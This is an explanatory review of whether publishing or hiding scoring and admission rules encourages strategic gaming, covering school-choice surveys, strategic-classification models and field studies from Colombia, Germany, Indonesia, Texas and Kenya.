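Tasnim and colleagues tested whether information about the risks of gaming might deter parents from trying it. They surveyed about 140 parents whose children were about to enter the 2025 lottery, recruited through an organisation that advises Amsterdam families on schools. More than half the parents had a master's degree or a doctorate.

The survey asked parents to imagine that they preferred school A, then B, then C. It also described two oversubscribed schools, X and Y, that they did not want, and explained that listing such schools might be advantageous. Parents chose between an honest list (A, B, C), a mildly strategic one (A, B, X) and an aggressive one (A, X, Y). They chose first without probabilities, then with probabilities that made gaming risky and not very rewarding, and finally with a 90% chance that the aggressive list would win a place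 at A.

| What parents saw | Honest | Mild | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probabilities | 80.1% | 14.2% | 5.7% |
| Probabilities, gaming risky | 57.4% | 38.3% | 4.3% |
| Probabilities, gaming favourable | 40.4% | 20.6% | 39.0% |

Tasnim and colleagues conclude that openness may reduce harmful gaming if authorities explain the risks clearly. They emphasise that honesty was the most common choice in all three scenarios, though only narrowly in the third. About six in ten parents avoided the aggressive list even when it offered a 90% chance of their favourite school. They also cite their earlier simulation, in which strategic lists improved the outcome for only 1 to 2% of students. If parents overestimate what they can gain by gaming, accurate figures should discourage them.

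But the share of parents who submitted a false list more than doubled after the first disclosure, from about 20% to 43%, even though the odds chosen for the survey made gaming look unattractive. The only sign of deterrence is the fall in aggressive lists from 5.7% to 4.3%, a difference of two people. The paper's significance test compares the second scenario with the third, so it shows that parents respond to better odds, but not how they respond to being told their odds for the first time.

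It is also hard to tell how much of the first change was due to disclosure. Every parent saw the scenarios in the same order, and some may have switched lists because they thought a repeated question needed a new answer. Showing half of them the probabilities from the start would have helped to separate the two effects. The survey also did not ask parents what odds they had assumed in the first scenario, so we cannot tell whether the figures corrected an overestimate of the benefits of gaming.

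The choices were hypothetical, and a parent may be bolder with an imaginary child than with a real one. Tasnim and colleagues calculated the odds from Amsterdam's past placement data, but under a rank-minimising rule, which keeps pupils as high on their lists as possible overall. Under such a rule, a pupil whose lower choices are all heavily contested may keep the top one, because moving that pupil down would worsen the overall result more. The earlier simulation also studied rank minimisation. Amsterdam still uses deferred acceptance with a guarantee, where padding can also help, but for another reason and with different odds.

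The paper also fits a statistical model in which parents weigh their hope of getting into a top school against their fear of getting no place. Its figures for the model's fit are inconsistent. A measure that cannot exceed 1 appears as 0.276 in the text and 1.73 in a table. The log-likelihood is also positive, which is impossible for a model of choices among three lists. None of the individual characteristics in the model, such as income or education, had a statistically significant effect. The finding that parents aiming for competitive tracks are more cautious therefore deserves little weight.

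The survey gives some reason to doubt that disclosure would lead many families to the most extreme strategy, since most parents who gamed when the odds were poor chose the milder list. Tasnim and colleagues suggest building interactive tools that show families their chances under different ranking strategies. These tools would help parents avoid bad gambles, but if the rule rewards some false lists, they would also help parents find one that works.

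### Information before the deadline

New York breaks ties between applicants with a lottery number, and in the early 2020s it began showing each family its child's number in the online application. The number is a long string of digits and letters, and its first character, which runs from 0 to 9 and then a to f, roughly shows how good it is. A number beginning with 0 is in the best sixteenth. If a child's number begins with c, about three-quarters of applicants are ahead.

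The computer scientist Amélie Marian collected results from other parents to work out how lottery numbers affected admissions. In *Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability through Crowdsourcing* (2023), she argues that families had been wasting choices on schools they had little chance of entering, and that many children went unmatched. Because parents volunteered their results, her data are better suited to explaining the lottery than to measuring how families changed their lists once they knew their numbers.

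A lottery number is more useful when a family can compare it with last year's cutoffs. If the list is limited to 12 choices, as New York's was, a family with a bad number and 15 acceptable schools might leave off three where it has almost no chance. This technically misreports the family's preferences, but it does not displace another child, and it makes the family's own child less likely to end up without a place. A family with a bad number and room left on its list may have good reason to look at more schools.

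Chile has tested how families respond to a warning that they might not get a school place. Its national school admissions system also uses deferred acceptance, and families can list as many schools as they like. Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues (2022) found in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* that applicants systematically underestimated their risk of getting no place. Because finding out about schools takes effort, overconfident families stopped searching too soon. The application platform therefore began to warn families whose predicted risk was above 30%, while they still had time to change their lists.

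The researchers evaluated warnings to applicants at high risk of getting no school place in Chile and in New Haven, Connecticut, using randomised trials and comparisons of applicants just above and below the threshold for a warning. About 22% of those at high risk responded by adding schools to their applications. This reduced their risk of getting no place by 58%, and they enrolled at schools that raised test scores by 0.10 standard deviations more. Most applicants who received a warning did not respond, either because they wanted no other school or because the message did not persuade them.

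The warnings did not encourage gaming because under deferred acceptance a family can add a school at the bottom of its list without reducing its chances at the schools above. The platform estimated a family's risk from the list the family had already written and left the family to find other schools it liked. In Amsterdam the same warning could encourage gaming. A family there could fill its last five lines with oversubscribed schools in order to fail in the main round and qualify for the extra places. The family would learn from the warning that this plan was likely to work.

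## Scores that people can change: known rules against hidden ones

A school district can design its rule so that families lose nothing by being honest, because all it needs from them is their preferences. A lender, an employer or a welfare office needs facts about people, and people can often change how those facts look. If the scoring rule is known, anyone just below the pass mark has a reason to raise their score. The decision-maker can allow for this when it sets the pass mark, or it can hide the rule and hope that people cannot work out what to change. In several mathematical models that compare the two approaches, hiding the rule makes decisions worse, though this result depends heavily on what people do when they don't know the rule.

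Most of these models build on *Strategic Classification* by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), which describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury chooses a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may spend money or effort changing their features to win acceptance. Jury succeeds if its decisions are right for people as they were before any changes.

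Write *f*(*u*) = 1 if the rule accepts someone with score *u* and 0 if it rejects them. Let *c*(*x*, *u*) be the cost of moving from score *x* to score *u*, and *v* the value of being accepted. A person who starts at *x* chooses

Δ(*x*) = the *u* that maximises *v* · *f*(*u*) − *c*(*x*, *u*).

Someone the rule would reject makes the least burdensome change that gets them accepted, provided the burden is smaller than the value of acceptance. Everyone else changes nothing. This behavior is called the person's best response.

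### A pass mark that everyone knows

Suppose a lender scores applicants from 0 to 10, with starting scores spread evenly over that range. Those who start at 5 or more will repay. Applicants can raise their scores, perhaps by opening extra credit cards, but this makes nobody more likely to repay. The trouble of gaining each point offsets 1 unit of benefit, and a loan is worth 2 units to an applicant, so nobody will raise their score by more than two points. Assume that applicants who would exactly break even do raise their scores.

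If the lender publishes a threshold of 5, everyone who starts at 3 or above can reach it, and the lender accepts many people who won't repay. If it publishes 7, applicants who start at 5 or above reach it and the rest give up. The lender then sorts everyone correctly, but people who started between 5 and 7 had to raise their scores to get a loan they already deserved.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call this cost the social burden. They define it as the least a qualified person would have to spend to be accepted, averaged over all qualified people.

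| Published threshold | Applicants wrongly accepted | Social burden |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 0 |
| 6 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 7 | 0% | 0.4 |

Of the three thresholds, the best for the lender is the worst for honest applicants. Comparing published and hidden rules only by the lender's mistakes leaves out this harm to honest applicants.

### What happens when people guess

Hiding the threshold does not necessarily stop people from responding to it. Hardt and colleagues warned that details of a rule may leak, and that outsiders can often learn about it from its decisions. For example, volunteers in Germany pooled their data to try to reconstruct the secret formula of the credit bureau SCHUFA.

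Suppose the lender keeps its threshold of 7 secret and everyone guesses 6. Applicants who start between 4 and 6 climb to 6, and those already above 6 stay put. The lender now rejects everyone who started between 5 and 7, who make up 20% of all applicants and would all have repaid. If the secret threshold is 5 instead, the lender accepts people who started between 4 and 5 and won't repay. No other secret threshold would sort everyone correctly, because everyone who started between 4 and 6 now has the same score.

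Even a guess very close to the true cutoff of 7 can have bad results. If everyone guesses 6.9, they are wrong about only the 1% of scores between 6.9 and 7. But applicants who start below 6.9 raise their scores to exactly 6.9 and fail, so the lender still rejects the same 20%. Guessing too high does less damage here. If everyone guesses 8, applicants who start at 6 or above reach 8 and pass, while those between 5 and 6 wrongly decide that raising their scores isn't worth the effort.

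Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, measure this damage. Let err(*f*, *g*) be the share of people the decision-maker misjudges when it uses rule *f* and people respond to their guess *g*. The price of opacity is

err(*f*, *g*) − err(*f*, *f*),

where *f* is a rule designed with gaming in mind. It is the error of the hidden rule minus the error of the same rule when published. With a threshold of 7 and a guess of 6, the price is 20 percentage points.

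The difference can also be negative. A lender that ignored gaming and set its threshold at 5 would wrongly accept 20% of applicants if it published the rule, but only 10% if it hid the rule and everyone guessed 6. Secrecy reduces the errors caused by this poorly chosen threshold, but publishing a threshold of 7 would reduce them further.

In this model, hiding a given rule can turn acceptances into rejections but never the reverse. Anyone who is accepted after acting on a wrong guess about the rule has found a change that works and that they are willing to make. They could have made that change, or an easier one, if they had known the rule. The price of opacity therefore depends on how many of the extra people rejected are qualified.

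Ghalme and colleagues use this to find a condition under which the price must be positive. Let *E* be the group of people whose result changes when the decision-maker hides the rule. The price is positive if

P(*E*) > 2 err(*f*\*, *f*\*) + 2ε₁.

Here *f*\* is the best rule the decision-maker could have published, and ε₁ is how much higher the error rate of its actual rule would be if published. The right-hand side is therefore twice the error rate the actual rule would have if published.

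To see why this condition is enough, suppose the published rule misjudges 5% of people and hiding it changes the result for 12%. Each change either corrects a mistake or creates one. At most 5% can be corrections, because the published rule misjudged only 5%, so at least 7% must be new mistakes. Hiding the rule therefore raises the error rate by at least two percentage points. If the condition fails, hiding the rule may still increase errors, but this argument does not prove it.

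Ghalme and colleagues also ran simulations in which each person guessed the rule from a sample of other people's features and results. In a simple case with a single score that followed a bell curve, hiding the rule raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when people saw only a few examples. The increase levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen roughly 100, even though their guesses were by then almost exactly right.

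Hiding the rule reduced accuracy less on 20,222 loan applications from Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. The loss was about nine percentage points when applicants saw few examples and still about four when they saw 4,096. The applications were real, but the applicants' responses were simulated, and the "correct" answers came from Prosper's own risk scores, not from whether people repaid.

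Two assumptions make secrecy look especially bad here. The first is that people aim for the threshold they have guessed, with no safety margin. Without that assumption, an applicant who guessed 6.9 could climb to 7.1 to be safe and get the loan. The second is that the decision-maker designs its rule for people who know it, then hides the rule without adjusting it to what they will guess. Ghalme and colleagues call such a decision-maker an "optimistic firm".

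### Rules that change as the decision-maker learns

A lender that revises its rule after each mistake faces a further problem if applicants know only its earlier rules. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) study this case. In their model, people arrive one at a time and respond to a weighted average of past rules, much as families use earlier years' cutoffs. Each step back in time multiplies a rule's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. When γ is close to 0, people respond almost entirely to the latest rule they know of. When it is close to 1, they give old rules nearly as much weight as recent ones.

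Shao and colleagues compare known and hidden rules by the most mistakes a decision-maker might have to make before finding a good rule. In some situations, hiding the current rule multiplies this bound by about 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. Intuitively, the decision-maker has to wait for people's estimates of the rule to catch up before it can see how they respond to a correction. In other situations, the multiplier is *k*, the largest number of different starting profiles that people could turn into the same final profile. Their proposed method keeps the bound to roughly the product of the two factors.

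The factor *k* can appear even when the rule is public. People with no chance of acceptance under a published rule usually have no reason to change their features, so the decision-maker sees their original profiles. If they change their features anyway, the decision-maker can't tell which of up to *k* profiles they started with, and its bound rises by the same factor. Secrecy is harmful partly because it encourages these pointless changes.

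These multipliers apply to the worst possible sequence of applicants, so they do not predict how many extra mistakes a typical lender would make. Shao and colleagues assume that some rule would judge everyone correctly, that the decision-maker never randomises, and that it learns the truth about each person after deciding. The last assumption does not hold for lenders, because they never find out whether someone they refused would have repaid.

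Publication also helps in models where the decision-maker draws its rule at random. In *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification*, Ahmadi, Blum and Yang (2024) compare people who know only the probabilities when they respond with people who see which rule was drawn first. They measure regret, the number of mistakes beyond those that the best single rule would have made. When people respond before the draw, regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants, so the decision-maker may never match that rule's accuracy. When people see the draw first, the decision-maker can keep regret growing more slowly than the number of applicants, so its average excess of mistakes per applicant shrinks towards zero.

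*On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) improved the second result. When people see the draw, the best achievable regret grows as √(*T* log *n*) for *T* applicants and *n* candidate rules, the same rate as when nobody can change their features.

Part of the explanation is that the decision-maker can occasionally announce that it will accept everyone. Applicants then have no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees their true features. In one of Hutton and colleagues' methods, which assumes that one candidate rule is perfect, a decision-maker with 100 candidate rules and 10,000 applicants would do this about 2% of the time. The announcement has to be public, because an applicant who doubted it would still try to look good. But few real lenders would lend to 2% of applicants without checking them.

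### When hiding the rule does better

Hiding a rule works well if it stops people from responding to it. If our lender could keep everyone at their starting score, a secret threshold of 5 would sort applicants correctly, just as a published threshold of 7 does, but without any social burden on those who are qualified.

*Price of Transparency in Strategic Machine Learning* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2016) defines the price of transparency as the designer's error under a published rule divided by its error when people report truthfully. The paper assumes that people report truthfully when the rule is hidden. The ratio can't fall below 1, so it can show how much publication increases error but not whether secrecy might increase it more. Assuming truthful reports is most plausible when the rule uses a proxy that few people would think of. One of the paper's examples is the number of books in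 a child's home, which predicts success at school. Parents would buy books if they knew that a school counted them, but they might never guess that it did.

Secrecy can also work when people do respond, if the decision-maker knows what they will guess. Suppose all our lender's applicants guess that the threshold is 5. Those who start between 3 and 5 raise their scores to exactly 5. By secretly setting the threshold just above 5, the lender can reject them and accept almost everyone who was qualified from the start, without making the qualified applicants raise their scores. This can't last, because later applicants will hear that people with a score of 5 were refused.

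Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, consider people who are unsure of the rule and assign a probability to each possible one. The decision-maker can announce a set of possible rules, as long as it includes the true one. In one example, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2, people who score at least 1.9 are qualified, and people will raise their score by up to one point to be accepted. If the decision-maker publishes the exact threshold, the best choice is 2. Everyone who starts at 1 or above can reach it, so the decision-maker is right about only 55% of people.

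Now suppose people think there is a 90% chance that the threshold is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, when it is actually 2. Someone at 1.85 already expects a 90% chance of passing. Moving to 2 would raise that chance by 10 percentage points, a gain worth 0.1, but would cost 0.15, so they stay where they are. For someone at 1.95, the same gain would cost only 0.05, so they move. Only qualified people gain enough to move to 2, and the decision-maker gets every case right.

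The announcement that the threshold is either 1.8 or 2 only repeats what people already believed, so the improvement that Cohen and colleagues present as a benefit of partial release comes from keeping people misinformed. Many unqualified people work to raise their scores to 1.8 and are still rejected. Publishing the threshold also does badly here because it would have to be 2.9 to sort people correctly, which is above the top of the scale.

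Our lender's case shows how announcing a threshold can do more than keeping it secret. Suppose the lender cannot change its threshold of 6, and applicants think any value from 4 to 8 is equally likely.

- If the lender says nothing, each extra point adds a quarter to an applicant's chance. That is worth 0.5 and costs 1, so nobody moves, and the lender wrongly rejects applicants between 5 and 6.
- If it publishes 6, applicants between 4 and 5 climb to the threshold, and the lender wrongly accepts them.
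- If it says that the threshold is between 5.5 and 7, each extra point within that range is worth about 1.33. Anyone who moves therefore goes all the way to 7. This pays for applicants from 5 upwards and for nobody else, so the lender sorts everyone correctly.

The announcement has the same effect as publishing a threshold of 7, including the burden on qualified applicants. The announcement helps because the lender could not change the threshold itself.

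The case for secrecy also depends on which mistakes matter more. For rules with a single threshold at or above the level at which people are qualified, Cohen and colleagues prove that full publication minimizes wrongful rejections, whatever people believe beforehand. Publishing nothing never produces more wrongful acceptances than full publication. A bank that mainly fears bad loans therefore has a better argument for secrecy than a welfare office that mainly fears turning away poor families.

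In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* by Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), people are more cautious and change their features only if the change would satisfy every rule the decision-maker has said it might use. For example, an employer could announce that its interview will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms. Candidates would have to prepare for both, which is easier for those already good at both.

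Hikri and Rosenfeld find that hiding only the threshold has a limited effect. Cautious people aim for the strictest threshold they have been told is possible, as if changing their score had become harder. Announcing several possible rules, without saying which one applies, can have a larger effect. In one simulation, a rule designed for full publication was 88.4% accurate. Announcing two possible rules raised accuracy to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. The simulation was well suited to this approach because being qualified depended on a combination of three conditions, not on a single weighted score.

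On American employment data with simulated responses, accuracy rose as Hikri and Rosenfeld allowed more uncertainty, then levelled off. But when they made a rule vague after designing it for publication, accuracy soon fell to about 50%. Ghalme and colleagues' optimistic firm makes a similar mistake by hiding a rule it designed for people who could see it.

### Publication that moves effort to features that matter

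In the models so far, changing a feature never makes anyone more qualified. *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) includes one feature that people can only game and another that can make them more qualified. An employer wants to hire strong applicants but cannot directly see which applicants are strong. It can see education, which makes any worker more productive and which strong applicants can get more easily. It has also found a proxy, such as wearing glasses, that is more common among strong applicants but has no effect on their work.

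Applicants know that education matters. If the employer hides its rule, they don't know which of many possible proxies it uses, so they don't try to acquire it. If the employer publishes the rule, everyone easily acquires the proxy, and it no longer helps the employer tell applicants apart.

A numerical example that meets Wang and colleagues' assumptions shows what can happen next. Of 100 applicants, 50 are strong and 50 are weak. A strong worker produces 16 and a weak one produces 0. Education adds 4 to either worker's output, and the salary is 10. Education costs strong applicants 6 and weak applicants 11. Among strong applicants, 80% wear glasses, compared with 20% of weak applicants.

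| | Hidden rule | Published rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets an education | Nobody | Strong applicants |
| Who gets hired | 40 strong, 10 weak | 50 strong |
| Employer's profit | 140 | 500 |
| Average gain per strong applicant | 8 | 4 |
| Average gain per weak applicant | 2 | 0 |

Under the hidden rule, a strong applicant already has an 80% chance of a job, so giving up 6 to be certain of one is not worthwhile. Publishing the rule removes the advantage of wearing glasses, so strong applicants have to study to stand out. The employer gains from better sorting and more productive workers, but both groups of applicants are worse off.

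With these numbers, the hidden rule also has a second equilibrium, in which strong applicants study because the employer expects them to. Publishing the rule would then change nothing. The employer gains from publishing it only if applicants were relying on the proxy while the rule was hidden.

When education costs the two groups nearly the same, both may study once the rule is public. The employer can then no longer tell them apart, but it may still profit if education raises productivity enough, and applicants can gain too. Wang and colleagues find that the employer and the applicants more often want opposite things. They also find that a more accurate proxy can strengthen the employer's case for publishing the rule, because strong applicants who can rely on the proxy have less reason to study.

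Applicants in the model never try to guess the hidden proxy, although such guessing did a lot of damage in Ghalme and colleagues' simulations. The case for publication depends instead on the employer having a feature like education, which is useful in itself and easier for the right people to acquire. A lender that could observe only how many credit cards people hold would have no such feature to steer them towards.

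### Unequal ability to adapt

The right threshold to allow for gaming depends on how far people can raise their scores, so no single threshold is right for two groups that can raise theirs by different amounts. Suppose each point costs 2 instead of 1 for a second group of our lender's applicants, so they can afford to climb only one point. With a published threshold of 7, the lender rejects qualified members of this group who start between 5 and 6, and those who start between 6 and 7 pay twice as much as other applicants for the same climb. A threshold of 6 would sort this group correctly, but applicants in the first group who start between 4 and 5 would then get loans they won't repay.

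*Addressing Strategic Manipulation Disparities in Fair Classification* (2022) gives each group its own cost function to represent such differences. Its example is credit in the United States, where African Americans face greater barriers to access than White Americans.

People also differ in how well they can guess a hidden rule. Ghalme and colleagues studied this with Prosper's social network, letting each simulated applicant learn from the results of people up to two links away. One woman would have got a loan if she had changed nothing. Because all but one of her contacts had been refused, she misjudged the rule, altered her features and was refused as well. Another applicant could have reached the threshold with changes that were worth making, but she had few contacts and wrongly concluded that it would take too much effort. When applicants had only a few examples to learn from, the hidden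 rule refused roughly half of the creditworthy people whom the published rule would have accepted.

Publishing the rule would have helped both women by showing each what she needed to do. It would not help an applicant who starts at 5.5 and pays 2 for every point, because she could not afford to reach the threshold of 7 even if she knew it.

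## What people did when scoring formulas became known

In the models, the damage from publishing a rule depends on how easily people can change their features, and the damage from hiding it depends on how well they can guess the rule. Field studies can measure both. They have found large responses in some places and hardly any in others, and some of the largest came from officials and doctors who fill in forms on other people's behalf.

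### Officials and doctors who alter the record

In the early 1990s Colombia began using a proxy means test to choose beneficiaries for its social programmes, including health insurance. Interviewers visited households, which qualified if their poverty scores fell on the poor side of an eligibility line.

In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2011) examined how many households had each poverty score. Poverty does not change abruptly at an eligibility cutoff, so similar numbers of households should fall just to either side of it. But at about the time the government released the formula to local officials, a sharp break appeared exactly at the cutoff, with many more households just on the eligible side than just beyond it.

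The break alone does not show who changed the scores, but other evidence points to local politicians. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, and where a few grateful voters therefore mattered most. In an earlier version of the paper, Camacho and Conover also report that the number of interviews rose around local elections even before officials had the formula. Politicians could already win favour by bringing more households into the system. Once they had the formula, they could work out which answers would make a particular household eligible.

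Families tried to influence their scores too. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) quotes Camacho and Conover on anecdotes of people hiding their assets, or even "borrowing and lending children". But a family that hid its refrigerator without knowing the weights could not tell whether it had done enough. Many would have ended up well below the line or still above it. An official with the formula could lower a household's score just enough for it to qualify, which would explain why the extra scores were so close to the line.

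Björkegren and colleagues estimate that the manipulation was equivalent to 7% of Colombia's national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover had no comparison group of towns whose officials never received the formula, so another change at the same time may have contributed to the break. Their method also cannot identify which households had false scores, and some may have been poor families whom the formula would have wrongly refused.

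Colombia gave its formula to people who could change the answers, but most of the people who might have caught them doing so still didn't have it. The break in the scores is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if everyone could see the weights.

Doctors who put patients on transplant lists are in a similar position to Colombia's officials. Germany ranks most liver patients by a published score called MELD, which uses blood tests to estimate how soon a patient will die without a transplant. Being on dialysis raises the score. In 2012 it emerged that doctors at several German hospitals had made patients look sicker than they were, in some cases by reporting dialysis that never happened. Each patient who moved up the list this way could take a liver from someone in more urgent need.

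The scandal may also have reduced the supply of organs. The number of deceased donors in Germany fell 27%, from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013. It had already fallen by about 7% in the year before the scandal, so loss of trust probably explains only part of the decline.

In the 1990s, American rules gave liver patients in intensive care higher priority for transplants. Federal prosecutors accused the University of Illinois at Chicago of putting patients in intensive care who did not need it, so that they would get livers sooner. The university paid $2 million to settle the case in 2003, so no court ruled on the accusation. By then the United States had switched to MELD, which uses blood test results and takes no account of whether a patient is in intensive care. It is harder for doctors to change a blood test result than to move a patient to another ward, but they can still report false information,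 as the German cases showed.

Neither transplant case shows what secrecy would have achieved. The patients' doctors need to know what counts as urgent, so an allocation body could hardly hide the criteria from them.

### Households that hide what they own

Households in Indonesia know which possessions the government asks about when it selects people for social programmes, but not how much each one counts. Every three or four years, interviewers collect the information door to door. The 2015 round covered 25 million households, roughly the poorer 40% of the country. Beforehand, officials held meetings in every village and urban neighbourhood to explain that the answers would help determine who received benefits.

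In *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020) worked with the Indonesian government to randomly vary two of the questions across the country's 34 provinces. Interviewers in some provinces asked whether the household had a flat-screen television, and those in the others asked how many rooms it had. A separate draw determined whether they asked about active SIM cards or modern toilets. Interviewers repeat most questions in the next round, so a household that wanted to stay eligible had some reason to put off buying a television after being asked about one.

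About six months later, a separate national survey asked roughly 300,000 households about all four items. Households in the provinces with the television question were 15% less likely to report owning a flat-screen set. Only about 11% of Indonesian households owned one, so the difference was less than two percentage points. A year later it had disappeared. The other three questions had no detectable effect on what people reported.

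Banerjee and colleagues also obtained sales figures from a market research firm that covered 85 to 90% of the market for large flat-screen televisions. Sales had not fallen in the provinces where interviewers asked about televisions. The researchers calculate that underreporting caused at least 96% of the drop in reported ownership.

These households gained nothing by hiding a television from the national survey, because the government does not use the survey to select beneficiaries and the agencies that do the selecting cannot see identifiable answers. Some people apparently did not know or believe this. The households had more reason to lie in the 2015 interviews, but the experiment did not measure how many did.

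Households in the experiment also had much less information than a published formula would have given them. They learned that the government was interested in televisions, but not how much owning one would count against them. The official questionnaire covered 34 housing characteristics and assets, so any one of them might have mattered little. Banerjee and colleagues cite an estimate that a household that fully understood the Indonesian formula would face the equivalent of a 15% tax on its consumption, which would be enough to change what many families buy. The effects in the experiment may have been small because the weights were secret, so they do not prove that a government can safely publish the weights.

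### Families that choose another high school

Texas had a public admissions rule that was easy to understand. Beginning in 1998, students who graduated in the top 10% of their high school class were guaranteed a place at any public university in the state, including the most selective. A student who ranked 60th out of 400 at a competitive magnet school would miss the cutoff, but the same student might have ranked 20th and got in from a neighbourhood school of the same size with weaker classmates.

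*Jockeying for Position* (Cullen, Long and Reback, 2011) compared students' moves between eighth and tenth grade before and after the rule took effect. Among students with both a reason and an opportunity to choose a school strategically, as many as 25% enrolled at a different high school to improve their chances. They tended to choose the neighbourhood school over a more competitive magnet school.

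The statewide effect was small. The UCLA Faculty Association noted in *The Affirmative Action Controversy* (2011) that few students could choose their school strategically. Those who did, whatever their race, typically pushed minority students, whom the rule was meant to help, out of the top tenth at their new schools, and minority students' share of the eligible group fell slightly.

A before-and-after comparison cannot fully separate the rule's effects from those of other changes in Texas. The state's public universities had recently stopped considering race in admissions, which also affected many students' chances. The 25% estimate is an upper figure for a selected group, so it is weak evidence of how a typical family behaved.

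Whether these students were gaming the rule is debatable. Moving did not make them better students, but they did not falsify anything, and the neighbourhood schools gained some strong pupils. A university that wanted to admit the best students in Texas would object to the strategy more than would a legislature that wanted universities to draw on every part of the state.

### The same formula hidden and disclosed

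Unlike these studies, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, compared people who could see a formula with similar people who could not. Their participants, 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as Kenyan lenders do to decide how much credit to offer. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people for resembling a particular type of person. One weekly message, for example, offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app classified the participant as a high earner.

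The researchers chose at random who would see the formula. One group learned only what the app was designed to predict. The other also received the formula in plain words, which stated how many shillings were added for every ten calls and taken off for every ten texts, and could use sliders to work out the payment in advance.

Participants who could not see the formula were bad at guessing it. Across all the types of person the app tried to identify, 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour went in the direction the formula rewarded, compared with 75.4% for participants who could see it. Most of the individual estimates were too imprecise to be statistically significant.

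In earlier weeks, the researchers had paid people to change one behaviour at a time, for example by making more calls. They used the results to estimate how hard each behaviour was to change. Suppose someone naturally sends *x*₀ texts a week, and the formula pays *β* cents for each text. In the researchers' model, changing the number to *x* costs the person

½*c*(*x* − *x*₀)²,

so each further text is more trouble than the last. The person does best by choosing

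*x* = *x*₀ + *β*/*c*.

The standard formula for income subtracted 0.395 cents for each text sent. The researchers estimated *c* for texts at 0.035, so the model predicts that a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The formula added 0.625 cents for each call made, but the estimated *c* for calls was 0.48, so the model predicts only about one extra call a week.

If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, adding the same amount to every score would correct for it. But Björkegren and colleagues estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability finds it twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th. A low text count therefore no longer shows whether a person earns a lot or is just good at gaming.

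The researchers therefore built a second formula, with weights that should predict best after people had responded to them. In the formula for predicting income, the penalty on texts sent fell from 0.395 cents to 0.107, but the reward for calls fell only to 0.542 cents. The new formula also counted evening texts instead of texts received, because evening texts were harder to change.

The table gives the typical error in dollars, averaged across all the characteristics the app predicted. The measure, root mean squared error, gives extra weight to large errors.

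| | Standard formula | Formula that allows for gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula increased its error by 23%. Switching to the second formula at the same time would have limited the increase to 9.3%. The second formula's lower error under disclosure was statistically significant across all the characteristics together, but not for income alone.

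By these figures, the price of opacity is negative. Even the formula designed with gaming in mind was 42 cents more accurate when hidden. In Ghalme and colleagues' simulations, secrecy was very harmful because people aimed for a pass mark and narrowly missed it. The Kenyan formula had no pass mark and paid a little more for each rewarded action, within a minimum and a maximum, so a slightly wrong guess could not turn a large payment into nothing. Participants also had only a week to respond to each offer, and less chance to learn from other people's results than borrowers would have.

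However, the increase in error from disclosure disappeared in one of the researchers' own checks. In the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) repeat the comparison using only people they had never paid to change the behaviours in the formula concerned. The standard formula's error was $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when disclosed. For the formula that allows for gaming, the error was $4.41 when hidden and $4.11 when disclosed. The estimates for the hidden formulas are imprecise, so the check does not show that disclosure helped, but it does make the 23% figure less certain. The formula that allows for gaming still did better than the standard one when both were disclosed, and this is the experiment's more dependable finding.

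The app's predictions were also not very accurate to begin with. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence test scores, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment. A lender with a more accurate formula could lose more from gaming.

Björkegren and colleagues suggest that a decision-maker could estimate the harm from disclosure before revealing anything, by measuring how easily people can change each feature. For the formula that allows for gaming, their model predicted that disclosure would raise the error by 9.8%, close to the 9.3% they later observed. For the standard formula, it predicted an error of $7.78, much higher than the actual $4.64. The method may be good enough to identify features that a designer should avoid, but an agency that used it to assess its existing formula could greatly overestimate the danger of publishing.

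### What makes a response large or small

The Kenyan experiment gives the clearest evidence that how much people change a feature depends on how hard it is to change, because the researchers could offer similar people money for different behaviours. For each extra cent offered, the number of texts people sent rose 49 times as much as the number of people they called during working hours. The exact ratio is uncertain, but a large difference makes sense because someone can send a friend ten pointless texts in a few minutes, whereas calling ten different people takes time and airtime. Participants also found it harder to change complicated measures, such as how much their texting varied from day to day, than simple totals.

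An average response can hide large differences in how hard it is for people to change their plans. Most Texan families had no realistic choice of high school, so the rule had little effect on them. Students who could attend either a magnet school or their neighbourhood school may have found it fairly easy to switch, and many did. A decision-maker who looks only at the average could miss how much of the benefit goes to the families with the most options.

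How people respond to a known formula, and how much, depends partly on how easily the decision-maker can check each feature. Indonesians could hide a television under a cloth when the interviewer came, so they didn't need to give it up. In the 18th and 19th centuries, England and Scotland taxed houses by their number of windows, a rough guide to the owner's wealth. Banerjee and colleagues recount that owners boarded up their windows and lived in the dark. Lying about the windows was not much use because a tax collector could see them from the street. The Kenyan app likewise recorded calls and texts directly, so participants had to change what they did.

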